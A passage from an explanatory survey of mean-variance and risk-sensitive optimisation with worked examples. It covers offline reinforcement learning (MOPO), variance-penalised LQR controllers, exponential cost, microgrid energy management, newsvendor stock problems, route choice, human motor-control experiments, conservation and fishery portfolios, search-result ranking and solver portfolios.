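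*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this measure of chance, and that other researchers later used ensemble-based measures in MOPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in such methods as disagreement between models. That description fits the later versions better than the original. One successor to MOPO, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), penalises ignorance explicitly and has controlled real robots.

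Even the imperfect penalty helped in simulations. MOPO scored higher than the same kind of method without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, and higher than every other method tested on six of the 12. In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of it running straight ahead. Its average total reward was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. The best recorded run had a total reward of 2,312.

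The penalty works less well when the recordings contain expert behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) warns that MOPO often fails to match the expert in such data. In one of Yu and colleagues' own tests, with a hopping robot, copying the recorded actions scored 112 and MOPO scored 24.

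## What has mean-variance control shown in machines, stock-keeping, routing and human movement?

Control engineers began adding variance to their objectives in the 1960s, decades before anyone did the same with learning agents. They mostly studied linear systems with quadratic costs. In such a system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, plus noise. The cost sums the squared deviations from a target and the squared control effort. Since the outcome is a cost, the controller minimizes its mean plus λ times its variance.

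### Why the standard controller ignores the size of the noise

The standard controller for these systems, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), minimises expected cost. Suppose a push moves an object to position z, measured from the target, and noise with mean zero and variance W then shifts it. The object's expected squared distance from the target is z² + W. The controller can't change W, so it picks the same push whether the noise is weak or strong.

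The variance of the squared position does depend on the push. It is

4Wz² + 4zE[w³] + Var(w²).

The term 4Wz² penalizes distance from the target more heavily when the noise is stronger, so a controller that penalizes variance corrects deviations more strongly. The term 4zE[w³] is zero for symmetric noise. If the noise includes rare, large gusts in the positive direction, E[w³] is positive, and the controller can lower the variance by keeping the object slightly to the negative side of the target.

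### Minimal-cost-variance control

In the mid-1960s, Michael Sain worked out a controller that minimizes the mean of the total cost plus λ times its variance. Tabassum, Vuppala and colleagues (2021) give the equations in modern form in *Variance Reduction of Quadcopter Trajectory Tracking in Turbulent Wind*. The control is still the state multiplied by a fixed gain, but the gain now combines two matrices. One describes how the expected future cost depends on the state, and the other describes how the variance of that cost depends on the state. Both matrices also depend on the gain, so a computer has to solve for them together.

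Suppose a position in one dimension changes at a rate equal to the push plus white noise of variance W per second, and the cost per second is the squared position plus the squared push. The LQR has a gain of 1, whatever W is. With W = 1 and λ = 0.1, Sain's gain is 1.19, which raises the mean cost per second from 1 to 1.015 but lowers the growth in the variance of the total cost from 2 to 1.73 per second. With W = 4 and the same λ, Sain's gain is 1.79.

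Tabassum and colleagues call this gain optimal, but in the example with W = 1, a gain of 1.14 scores slightly better. Sain's equations give the best push at each step for a given later gain, so they describe an equilibrium policy, not the best fixed gain. When λW is 1 or more, the example has no equilibrium, because the best current gain is always larger than the later gain.

Tabassum and colleagues tested Sain's controller on a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, in wind from a detailed simulation of the lower atmosphere. The quadcopter flew a straight line 50 times with different wind data. In the direction with the strongest wind, the variance of the position error reached 0.245 square metres with the LQR but stayed below 0.08 with Sain's controller. The typical error also fell. To achieve this, the controls reacted earlier and changed more, but the paper doesn't report the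 mean total cost. It also tests only one setting of the LQR. An LQR with a heavier penalty on position errors would also have corrected harder, so the test doesn't show that the variance term was needed.

### Limiting the surprise at each step

Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, keep the LQR's expected cost as the objective but cap a different variance. They define it as the sum, over all steps, of the expected squared difference between the state penalty and its prediction one step earlier. Because it is a sum over steps, dynamic programming works, and the plan stays optimal when the controller recomputes it later.

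Their control law is

u = Kx + l + h,

where x is the state. The term h cancels the average wind, as in an ordinary LQR, and l shifts the target away from the side the rare gusts blow towards. To find the gain K, the engineer solves the usual LQR equations with the penalty matrix Q replaced by

Q + 4μQWQ,

where W is now the noise's covariance matrix and μ is larger when the ceiling is tighter. These are the two effects from the one-dimensional formula. The result is an ordinary regulator with different weights and a different target, so an engineer could in principle have reached it by tuning an LQR. The theory supplies the right weights.

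The paper's introductory example is a robot on a line, hit by a gust of size β with probability 1/β. Take β = 10. The controller cancels the current position and then aims some distance upwind of the target:

| Distance aimed upwind | Position without a gust | Position after a gust | Mean squared position | Its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (LQR) | −1 | 9 | 9 | 576 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 10 | 324 |
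| 3 | −3 | 7 | 13 | 144 |
| 5 (most cautious) | −5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

Moving the aim from 1 to 2 cuts the variance by 44% and raises the mean by only 11%. At the most cautious setting, the robot is always exactly 5 units from where it should be.

In the main test, also a simulation, a flying robot faced frequent moderate wind and occasional strong gusts in one direction, and weak wind in the other. The position gain tripled in the gusty direction, from 0.70 to 2.10, but rose only from 0.93 to 1.12 in the calmer one. Large penalties became much rarer. The robot did slightly worse in light wind and used more effort. Tsiamis and colleagues show these results as graphs and do not give numerical values for the mean and variance.

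Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints*, extend the method to systems whose state the controller can't fully observe. *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025) uses policy gradient to learn such a controller. Looking only one step ahead can make the controller short-sighted, a limitation acknowledged in the 2020 paper.

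### The variance of the total cost

Teng, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR*, derived an exact formula for the variance of the total discounted cost under any fixed gain that keeps the system stable. They used the formula to search for a good gain, though the search can stop at a local optimum.

They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to steer back to its lane. With the LQR, the total cost had a mean of 143 and a variance of about 630. At λ = 0.2, the mean was 29% higher, at about 185, and the variance was 65% lower, at about 220. Raising λ further reduced the variance much less. At λ = 5, the variance was still at least 150, and the mean had risen to roughly 250. Large sideways errors became less likely as λ rose, but large errors in the heading angle were least likely at moderate values.

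The best gain in this problem depends on where the vehicle starts, unlike the best gain in an ordinary LQR. Recalculating the gain halfway would therefore change the plan, just as re-optimising every year changed the investors' plans.

### Exponential cost

David Jacobson proposed another way to make a controller cautious in 1973, and Peter Whittle developed it further. For a total reward X, their criterion is

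−(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)],

with β above zero. To see the connection to variance, write the exponential as a series:

e^(−βX) = 1 − βX + β²X²/2 − …

Taking the average of each term, and using log(1 + y) = y − y²/2 + …, gives

log E[e^(−βX)] = −βE[X] + (β²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²) + …

The bracket is the variance. Dividing by −β gives

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)] = E[X] − (β/2)Var[X] + O(β²),

where O(β²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as β² when β is small. For small β, the criterion is therefore close to the mean-variance objective with λ = β/2.

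Dynamic programming works with this criterion because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the agent has already collected a reward of w, the factor e^(−βw) multiplies the expected value of every way of continuing by the same amount. So, unlike under the mean-variance objective, the best choice doesn't depend on w. In the coin example, the lucky agent accepts the second unit, because a guaranteed extra unit always adds exactly 1 to the score. Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*, cite a proof that exponential criteria are the only time-consistent risk measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes. They use the criterion to train a learning agent on processes that never end.

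The higher-order terms also matter. The next one adds β²/6 times the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean), so a chance of a large gain raises the score and a chance of a large loss lowers it. This removes Borch's objection. At β = 0.2, which matches λ = 0.1, the option that pays 101 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise scores 1.05, slightly more than a guaranteed payment of 1.

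For costs with long tails, however, those terms can dominate. Suppose the cost is the square of a normally distributed error with variance 1. The cost then has mean 1 and variance 2. At β = 0.1, the exponential cost is 1.12, close to the 1.10 from the mean and variance alone. At β = 0.4 it is 2.01, compared with 1.40, and from β = 0.5 it is infinite, so every controller looks equally bad. Control theorists call this "neurotic breakdown".

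Tsiamis and colleagues note that heavy-tailed noise can make the exponential objective infinite from the start, even though caution matters most with this kind of noise. In their 2020 test with the flying robot, the exponential controller designed for normally distributed noise used only the wind's covariance, and gusts still pushed the robot far off course.

### Power exchanged with the grid

A microgrid is a small local network with its own generators, consumers and batteries. *Independent policy gradient-based reinforcement learning for economic and reliable energy management* (Hu and Xia, 2025) considers several microgrids that share a connection to the main grid. The mean of the exchanged power measures how much electricity the microgrids buy or sell. Hu and Xia also penalise the steady-state variance of this power, because fluctuations can disturb the voltage. Each microgrid updates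 its own policy without a central controller.

Hu and Xia ran simulations in which they estimated the probabilities of changes in wind and demand from real records, using ten years of wind speeds from a US laboratory and a year of hourly demand in Ontario. Without energy management, a system with two microgrids bought a net average of 1.52 megawatts, and the variance of the exchanged power was 0.57. At λ = 0.3, the variance fell by a third, to 0.38.

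Hu and Xia describe the loss in the mean as slight but don't give the number in the text. Doing nothing was one of the available policies, so if the learned policy scored at least as well as that, its mean fell by at most 0.3 × (0.57 − 0.38), or 0.057 megawatts. That is less than 4% of the power bought.

Some of this loss came from the batteries, which waste a little energy in charging and discharging. The rest came from the policy sometimes discarding surplus wind power that consumers didn't need, instead of selling it. That makes sense if the grid operator wants less variation in both directions.

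Steady-state variance measures only part of the benefit, because it ignores the order of the values. Hu and Xia mention flickering lights as one of the harms, and flicker comes from rapid changes, which depend on that order.

### Stock-keeping

The standard one-period stock problem is the newsvendor. A seller buys q newspapers in the morning, sells as many as customers want, and throws the rest away. Suppose a paper costs 1 and sells for 4, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The mean profit is then

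3q − q²/50,

which is highest at q = 75. The variance of the profit is

16(q³/300 − q⁴/40,000),

which rises with every extra paper, because a larger order exposes more of the profit to the uncertain demand. At λ = 0.005 the best order is 50:

| Order | Mean profit | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 112.5 | 9,844 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 4,167 | 64.5 |

The seller gives up 11% of the mean profit and removes 58% of the variance.

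Caution can also mean ordering more, if running out is expensive. Suppose a repair shop buys a part for 3 and charges 4 for it, and pays 20 in compensation for each part it can't supply. It needs 10 parts in nine months out of ten, and 100 in the tenth. Unsold parts are worthless. Ordering 10 gives the best mean, a loss of 170 a month, with a standard deviation of 540. Ordering 85 loses exactly 215 every month. A manager who dislikes variance moves from 10 towards 85, in effect paying up to 45 a month for insurance.

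These calculations use made-up demand, so they show the direction of a variance penalty's effect but not how much a real shop would gain. The shop's manager also has to know how often busy months occur, and a year of records has a 28% chance of containing no busy months.

Over several days, the best orders depend on whether unsold stock carries over. If it doesn't, and the newsvendor fixes all the orders in advance and each day's demand is independent, the means and variances of the daily profits add up, so the best order for a single day is also best every day. If the newsvendor can adjust orders to the profit so far, then under the precommitment policy he orders less after good days, for the same reason that the committed investor sold shares after a good year. If unsold stock carries over, a large order on Monday also changes Tuesday's profit, so the newsvendor has to plan the days together,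 as in Xia and Yu's warehouse. With an exponential criterion, the order depends only on the day and the stock in hand, so the newsvendor can ignore past profits.

### Choosing a route

A driver who wants a short and predictable journey can minimise the mean travel time plus λ times its variance. If the driver chooses the whole route before leaving and the delays on different roads are independent, the means and variances of the roads add up along the route. The driver can therefore give each road a "length" equal to its mean plus λ times its variance and use any standard shortest-path method. These methods build the best route to a junction from the best routes to earlier junctions, which works because a later road adds the same amount to every route that uses it.

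The standard deviation is easier to interpret than the variance because it is in minutes, but the standard deviations of successive roads can't simply be added to get that of the whole trip. Suppose two roads lead to a bridge. The steady road always takes 10 minutes. The variable road averages 8 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. The road after the bridge averages 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4.

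| | Mean + standard deviation, to the bridge | Mean + standard deviation, whole journey | Mean + 0.25 × variance, to the bridge | Mean + 0.25 × variance, whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady road | 10 | 24 | 10 | 24 |
| Variable road | 11 | 23 | 10.25 | 24.25 |

The steady road has the lower mean plus standard deviation to the bridge, but the variable road has the lower total for the whole journey. A shortest-path method would discard the variable road at the bridge and so miss the best route. With mean plus variance, the steady road's total is lower by 0.25 both to the bridge and for the whole journey.

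Shortest-path methods can still help a driver find the route with the lowest mean plus standard deviation, because that route also has the lowest mean plus λ times variance for some λ. The driver can run the method for many values of λ and compare the resulting routes by mean plus standard deviation. In the example, the method finds the variable road for any λ below 0.22.

Independence is a strong assumption, because rain or a football match slows many roads at once. If a route has 20 roads, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the standard deviation of the journey is 8.9 minutes when the delays are independent and 29 minutes when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Adding up the variances would badly understate the risk in the second case. The method also doesn't cover drivers who change route on the way, because their later choices depend on earlier delays, which makes the problem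 a full MDP. The learned traffic signals described earlier instead make the network itself steadier.

### Human movement

The best evidence from real decision-makers comes from laboratory studies of how people move. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), six people spent one second steering a randomly drifting virtual ball towards a target line. They lost points for the square of the ball's final distance from the centre and for the square of the force they applied along the way. The researchers asked them to lose as few points as possible on average.

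This is a linear system with a quadratic penalty, so someone who cared only about the average should respond to a given position in the same way whatever the noise. Five of the six participants corrected significantly harder under strong noise when the penalty for force was low, and four did when it was high. They gave up more points for force, which they could control, to reduce the unpredictable loss at the end, as a variance-averse controller would.

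Nagengast and colleagues checked three other explanations, including delays and errors in people's vision, and none accounted for the change. They acknowledge that a controller that allows for errors in its model of the ball would behave similarly, so the experiment can't fully separate dislike of variance from caution about errors in the model.

Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, found a related bias when people estimated a target's position from unclear visual feedback. If some responses carried larger penalties than others, people favored those with smaller penalties when they were more uncertain.

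A second experiment tested the trade-off more directly and found mostly the opposite attitude. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011), 15 people chose between a sure and a risky effort. The sure option was to hold a handle 10 centimetres out against a spring-like force. For the risky option, they first had to try to hit a small target with a quick movement. They then held the handle at a shorter distance, against less force, if they hit the target, and at a longer distance if they missed. The researchers changed the target's size and the two distances to vary the mean effort while holding its variance at one of five levels. They then found the mean at which each person was equally likely to choose either option.

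They excluded one person whose aim changed during the experiment. Of the other 14, nine were risk-seeking, three were indistinguishable from neutral and two were risk-averse. For a typical risk-seeker, each extra unit of variance offset 0.12 centimetres of extra mean distance. At the highest variance, 24, that person would accept a mean of about 12.9 centimetres instead of a certain 10, which is 29% more force on average.

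The mean-variance model fitted these choices better than a model that ignored variance, and better than prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people distort both values and probabilities. The strength of the preferences is less certain than their direction. The researchers also fitted an exponential criterion, whose coefficient should be about four times the mean-variance one, but for most people it was less than twice as large. (The paper prints this criterion with opposite signs in two places. The version without the minus sign is right.)

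Nagengast and colleagues suggest that people avoided variance in one experiment and sought it in the other because the noise came from different sources. People couldn't control the ball's drift, but hitting the target depended on their own skill, and they may have been overconfident about it. The researchers didn't test this idea. The penalties also differed, since people lost points in one experiment and had to push harder in the other.

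Practice doesn't seem to remove these attitudes. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016), 15 people made 2,250 attempts at a task in which the best response time depended on how variable their own timing was. Those who took too much or too little risk on the first day mostly still did so on the ninth, and still earned less than they could have.

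## Can non-financial options be diversified like shares?

A driver takes one route and a robot follows one policy, so covariances between options played little part in most of the uses described so far. A conservation agency, a fishery manager or a search engine, however, can spread its effort over many options. Markowitz's case for diversification applies to these decisions if three conditions hold. The decision-maker must be able to divide effort among the options. The total payoff must equal the sum of each option's payoff times its share of the effort. And the decision-maker needs usable estimates of how the payoffs move together.

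### Buying wetlands

The Prairie Pothole Region, in the United States and Canada, contains grassland and shallow wetlands that many waterfowl depend on. The best wetlands have historically been in the centre of the region, but climate change may shift them, and nobody can predict exactly where. Ando and Mallory (2012), in *Optimal portfolio design to reduce climate-related conservation uncertainty*, treated parts of the region as assets and looked for the mixtures with the least uncertainty for a given expected benefit. Their portfolios gave 15% more benefit per dollar than simple diversification at the same risk. Compared with the land protected at the time, a portfolio could have 21% less uncertainty or 6% more expected benefit.

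Ando and Mallory's preliminary follow-up paper, *The Perils of Shortcuts in Efficient Conservation Portfolio Design* (2012), contains enough data to check how such a trade works. They divided the US part of the region into west, centre and east and assumed four equally likely climates. For each climate, they divided the estimated value of an acre of wetland by the price of the land. They excluded negative weights because wetland can't be sold short.

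The table shows dollars of wetland value per dollar spent. In the first pair of columns, land prices stay the same in every climate. In the second pair, land becomes cheaper where wetlands do well, which could happen if weather that suits waterfowl is bad for crops.

| Climate | Centre only, fixed prices | Half centre, half east, fixed prices | Centre only, changing prices | Half centre, half east, changing prices |
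|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 7.17 | 4.81 | 7.17 | 4.81 |
| 2 °C warmer | 6.22 | 4.85 | 7.81 | 5.99 |
| 4 °C warmer | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.39 | 4.92 |
| 4 °C warmer, 10% more rain and snow | 5.61 | 4.74 | 6.14 | 5.82 |
| Mean | 5.70 | 4.52 | 6.13 | 5.38 |
| Standard deviation | 1.24 | 0.49 | 1.69 | 0.53 |

With fixed prices, the half-and-half split lies on the efficient frontier. Its expected benefit is 21% lower than that of the centre alone, and its standard deviation is 60% lower. But it yields less than the centre alone in all four climates, which is Borch's objection in a real planning problem. The split is steadier only because it loses most of the gains in the good climates, and it doesn't help in the bad one.

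When prices change, the split is a true hedge. It lowers the mean by 12% and the standard deviation by 69%, and it raises the worst result from 3.39 to 4.81.

How the planner measures benefit matters just as much. Ando and Mallory converted an index of wetland quality to dollars, valuing the worst wetlands at $2,000 an acre and the best at $5,000. If the climate warms by 4 °C without extra rain, a dollar spent in the east buys 34% more on the original index than a dollar spent in the centre, so the east is a hedge even at fixed prices. When Ando and Mallory used the logarithms of the dollar values instead, the recommendations changed completely and the centre dropped out of every efficient portfolio.

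Ignoring land prices also reduces the expected benefit. An analysis of benefits alone favours the east, where land costs $1,213 an acre, compared with $698 in the centre. For a planner with $1 billion to spend, including prices in the analysis raised the highest attainable expected benefit by more than 40%.

### Objections to the wetland portfolios

Dunkel and Weber (2012), in *Improving risk assessment for biodiversity conservation*, objected that variance counts good surprises as risk, and recommended measures of shortfall instead. The table supports them, because judging each option by its result in the worst climate gives the sensible answer in both cases: the centre alone when prices are fixed, and the split when prices change.

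They also argued that climate risks in different places share global causes and may have heavy tails. Ando and Mallory's covariances partly capture the shared causes, since every region faces the same four climates. But four equally likely climates can't represent a rare disaster.

Members of a journal club at the University of Helsinki doubted that anyone could assign probabilities to the climates, which climate scientists are reluctant to do. The choice of probabilities affects the results. In the example with changing prices, the east becomes as good as the centre on average if the probability of 4 °C of warming without extra rain is raised from 25% to 50% and the other three are lowered equally.

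*When portfolio theory can help environmental investment planning to reduce climate risk* (Ando, Fraterrigo and colleagues, 2020) examined 26 conservation cases and found the method "broadly but not universally useful". It worked best when outcomes in different places were negatively correlated, when the second-best investment was almost as good as the best, or when several investments had little uncertainty.

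### Land that comes in whole parcels

An investor can buy any amount of a share, but a landowner may sell only the whole property. In *Reducing risk in reserve selection using Modern Portfolio Theory*, Runting, Beyer and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the portfolio weights with a yes-or-no choice for each of 1,225 properties around Moreton Bay in Australia. They used a budget of 50 million Australian dollars and 804 simulations of how rising seas might move the coastal wetlands. Wetlands migrate inland as the sea rises, so they could select a property only if they also selected at least half of the neighbouring properties from which wetlands might spread.

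Planning for a single climate scenario produced a high-risk reserve, even when that scenario was the worst one. The mean-variance method cut the variance by 49.8% but also reduced the expected benefit by 25.3%.

Choosing properties that offset one another added little at this point on the frontier. The 49.8% reduction in variance is only a 29% reduction in standard deviation. If the agency could have bought 25.3% less of every property in the original plan, it would have reduced the variance by 44% and saved a quarter of its money. The objective also treats unprotected land as having no benefit and no risk, so a planner with a high enough λ would buy no risky land at all. Requiring the agency to spend its whole budget, as in the Prairie Pothole studies, prevents this.

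Another approach is to use the portfolio method only where money can easily be divided. *Coupling Modern Portfolio Theory and Marxan* (Liang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses it to divide conservation effort for a rare goose among Chinese provinces, then uses Marxan, a standard program for designing reserves, to pick the sites.

Even money cannot always be allocated freely, because a county may not have enough land for sale to spend its share on. Kang (2022), in *Essays on Conservation Investment for Biodiversity under Future Uncertainties*, compared portfolios for Appalachian counties with and without this limit and concluded that leaving it out gives misleading advice.

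Benefits may not grow in proportion to investment either. The first thousand acres of a habitat may protect most of its species, so the next thousand protect few new ones. Popov, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Managing risk and uncertainty in systematic conservation planning with insufficient information*, warn that a model that assumes constant returns can then allocate too much money to one place. They consider solving the allocation problem under diminishing returns a key challenge for the field.

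### Too few climates

Shares have daily prices, but a conservation planner may have only a handful of climate forecasts for hundreds of sites. Jonathan Hoekstra of the World Wildlife Fund told Wu, in *Prairie Portfolio*, that conservationists haven't historically collected the data the method needs. Shah, Mallory and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-resolution conservation planning with limited climate-change information*, found that planning with limited forecasts could change expected benefits in the Prairie Pothole Region by as much as 30%.

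Popov and colleagues tested remedies from finance, including Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage, on 25 parts of the same region. They gave each method six climate forecasts and evaluated the resulting portfolios on all 35 available forecasts. When the six were representative, shrinkage came close to the "true" frontier, and every remedy beat an equal split. When all six assumed high emissions, shrinkage lost its advantage, because a better estimator can reduce noise but can't correct for climates missing from the sample. The "true" frontier also came from climate models, so the test can't detect errors that all 35 forecasts share.

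When there are more sites than forecasts, some mixtures of sites look riskless when they aren't. This is less of a problem when each parcel must be chosen whole or not at all, because that usually rules out those mixtures. However, it doesn't make the estimated covariances more accurate.

### Changing the portfolio later

The wetland studies assume that protection is permanent and that the planner chooses the whole portfolio at the start. In the example with changing prices, waiting to learn the climate before buying could raise the mean benefit from 6.13 to 6.89 per dollar. The planner would then choose the east after 4 °C of warming without extra rain and the centre otherwise. At fixed prices, the information would have no value because the centre is always best. The calculation assumes that the land is still available after the wait, which is doubtful wherever developers also want it.

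Fishery managers can revise their decisions more easily because they set catch limits repeatedly. Traditionally, they set each limit separately. Sanchirico, Smith and Lipton (2008), in *An empirical approach to ecosystem-based fishery management*, treated the species of Chesapeake Bay as a portfolio. They set the limits together, using the variances and covariances of fishing revenue since 1962, and constrained catches to sustainable levels. They reported gains from accounting for the covariances.

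Catches divide easily, and the revenues from different species can be summed, but fishing also changes the assets. Catching more small fish leaves less food for the larger fish that eat them, which lowers later revenue from the larger fish. An investor who buys a few shares doesn't affect the companies in this way, so the fishery manager's problem is closer to a Markov decision process (MDP) than to Markowitz's portfolio problem.

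Disease can also change the relationships between species. According to Resources' *Managing Fish Portfolios*, an oyster disease in the early 1980s changed how the bay's species interact. Suppose two species earn equal revenue, each with a standard deviation of 20%. At a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the total is 10%. If the correlation rises to 0.5, the standard deviation of the total rises to 17.3%. A manager who relies on the old records will underestimate the risk until they include enough years from after the change.

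*Applying portfolio management to implement Ecosystem-Based Fishery Management (EBFM)* extends the method to the northeastern United States and proposes a measure of excessive risk. But fishery authorities have been slow to adopt portfolios formally. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *How Can Portfolio Theory Facilitate Ecosystem-Based Fisheries Management?* attributes this to the gap between theory and practice.

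Some conservationists use "portfolio" more loosely. *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* covers both Markowitz's method and the general practice of spreading investments so that planners can adapt as technology, funding and priorities change. Planners don't need covariances for the looser version, but they can't use it to work out how much to invest in each option.

### Ranking search results

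Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the car or the animal. Search engines traditionally ranked documents by each one's probability of relevance, which can fill the first page of results with pages about cars. *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval* (Wang and Zhu, 2009) proposed treating the ranked list as a portfolio instead. The list's "return" is the sum of the documents' relevance scores, weighted more heavily for higher positions.

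The weights belong to the positions and are fixed, so the search engine chooses which document to put in each position. Trying every order would take too long, so Wang and Zhu fill the list from the top. For position k, they pick the document with the highest value of

mean − λwₖσ² − 2λσ(w₁σ₁ρ₁ + … + wₖ₋₁σₖ₋₁ρₖ₋₁).

Here the mean is the candidate's expected relevance, σ is the standard deviation of that relevance, w₁ is the weight of position 1, σ₁ is the standard deviation for the document already there, and ρ₁ is that document's correlation with the candidate. A candidate's score is lower when its relevance is uncertain and when it resembles the documents ranked above it.

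Suppose documents A and B are about the car and have expected relevance 0.80 and 0.75, while C is about the animal and has 0.60. All three have a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is 0.9 between A and B, and −0.5 between C and either of them. Let the position weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and λ be 2. A comes first, with a score of 0.71. For the second position the scores are:

- B: 0.75 − 0.054 − 0.162 = 0.534
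- C: 0.60 − 0.054 + 0.090 = 0.636

C therefore moves ahead of B, as it does whenever λ is above 1.19. Checking all six orders gives the same ranking here, but filling the list from the top doesn't always find the best order.

Wang and Zhu tested the method on five standard collections of documents and queries, with three ways of estimating relevance. It beat the traditional ranking in 175 of 180 comparisons, and 97 of the improvements were statistically significant. Wang and Zhu tuned λ on separate queries, and because λ = 0 gives the traditional ranking, a tuned version should rarely do much worse. Some of the largest percentage gains came from small counts. In one collection with 50 queries, the number whose top ten documents were all relevant rose by 500%, from one to six.

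On another 20 queries with many subtopics, the method also beat an older diversification technique in all 30 comparisons. With one way of estimating relevance, its top five documents covered 25.5% of the subtopics, compared with 23.4% for the older technique and 22.5% for the traditional ranking.

The best λ was positive when the aim was to find at least one or two relevant documents in the top ten, and negative when the aim was to find many. The sign changed because these measures of success don't add up in the way the portfolio formula assumes. Suppose two documents each have a 50% chance of being relevant. If they are always relevant together, the user has a 50% chance of finding two and otherwise finds none. If exactly one of them is always relevant, the user is certain to find one but never finds two. The expected number of relevant documents is 1 in both cases. So λ here mainly adjusts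 the amount of variety to the user's needs, and a negative value doesn't mean that anyone enjoys risk.

The covariances are also rough substitutes, since Wang and Zhu estimated correlations from the words that documents share rather than from records of which documents users found relevant together. *Has portfolio theory got any principles?* (2010) criticises the method for needing extensive tuning and proposes using a different ranking principle to set its parameters automatically.

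### Racing several solvers

Programs that solve hard puzzles often make random choices, so the same program may take a second on one attempt and hours on the next. In 1997 Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg proposed treating such programs as a portfolio, with processor time in place of money. They showed on a hard problem that a combination of programs could be both faster on average and less risky than any program in it.

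Suppose each attempt by a solver independently takes 1 minute with probability 0.9 or 100 minutes with probability 0.1. The computer can run one attempt until it finishes, run two at half speed until either finishes, or restart with new random choices whenever an attempt hasn't finished after a minute.

| Method | Mean time, minutes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.9 | 29.7 |
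| Two attempts sharing a processor | 4.0 | 19.7 |
| Restart after every minute | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Processor time can be divided in any proportion, but solution times don't average like share returns, because the first attempt to finish decides the result. If they did, splitting the processor between two attempts would leave the mean at 10.9 and lower the standard deviation to 21.0. Running both until one finishes lowers the mean as well. Choosing a portfolio of solvers therefore requires the whole distribution of times, especially the chance of an early finish, not just the means and covariances.

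Variance can even be an advantage. If a solver always takes 10 minutes, running two copies on one processor takes 20 minutes, so racing them only wastes time. In 2001 Carla Gomes and Bart Selman showed that a portfolio can benefit from a risky solver, one whose run times vary widely but which has a good chance of finishing early. For example, a solver that always takes 5 minutes is a better choice than the risky one on a single processor when restarts aren't possible. With two processors, running both solvers in parallel gives a mean time of 1.4 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.2, which is better than either solver alone.

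Racing works only if the attempts don't all get stuck together. If the puzzle itself causes the delay, both attempts take 100 minutes in the same cases, and running them on one processor doubles the mean time to 21.8 minutes. Restarting is even worse, because a puzzle that always needs 100 minutes is never solved if each attempt is cut off sooner.
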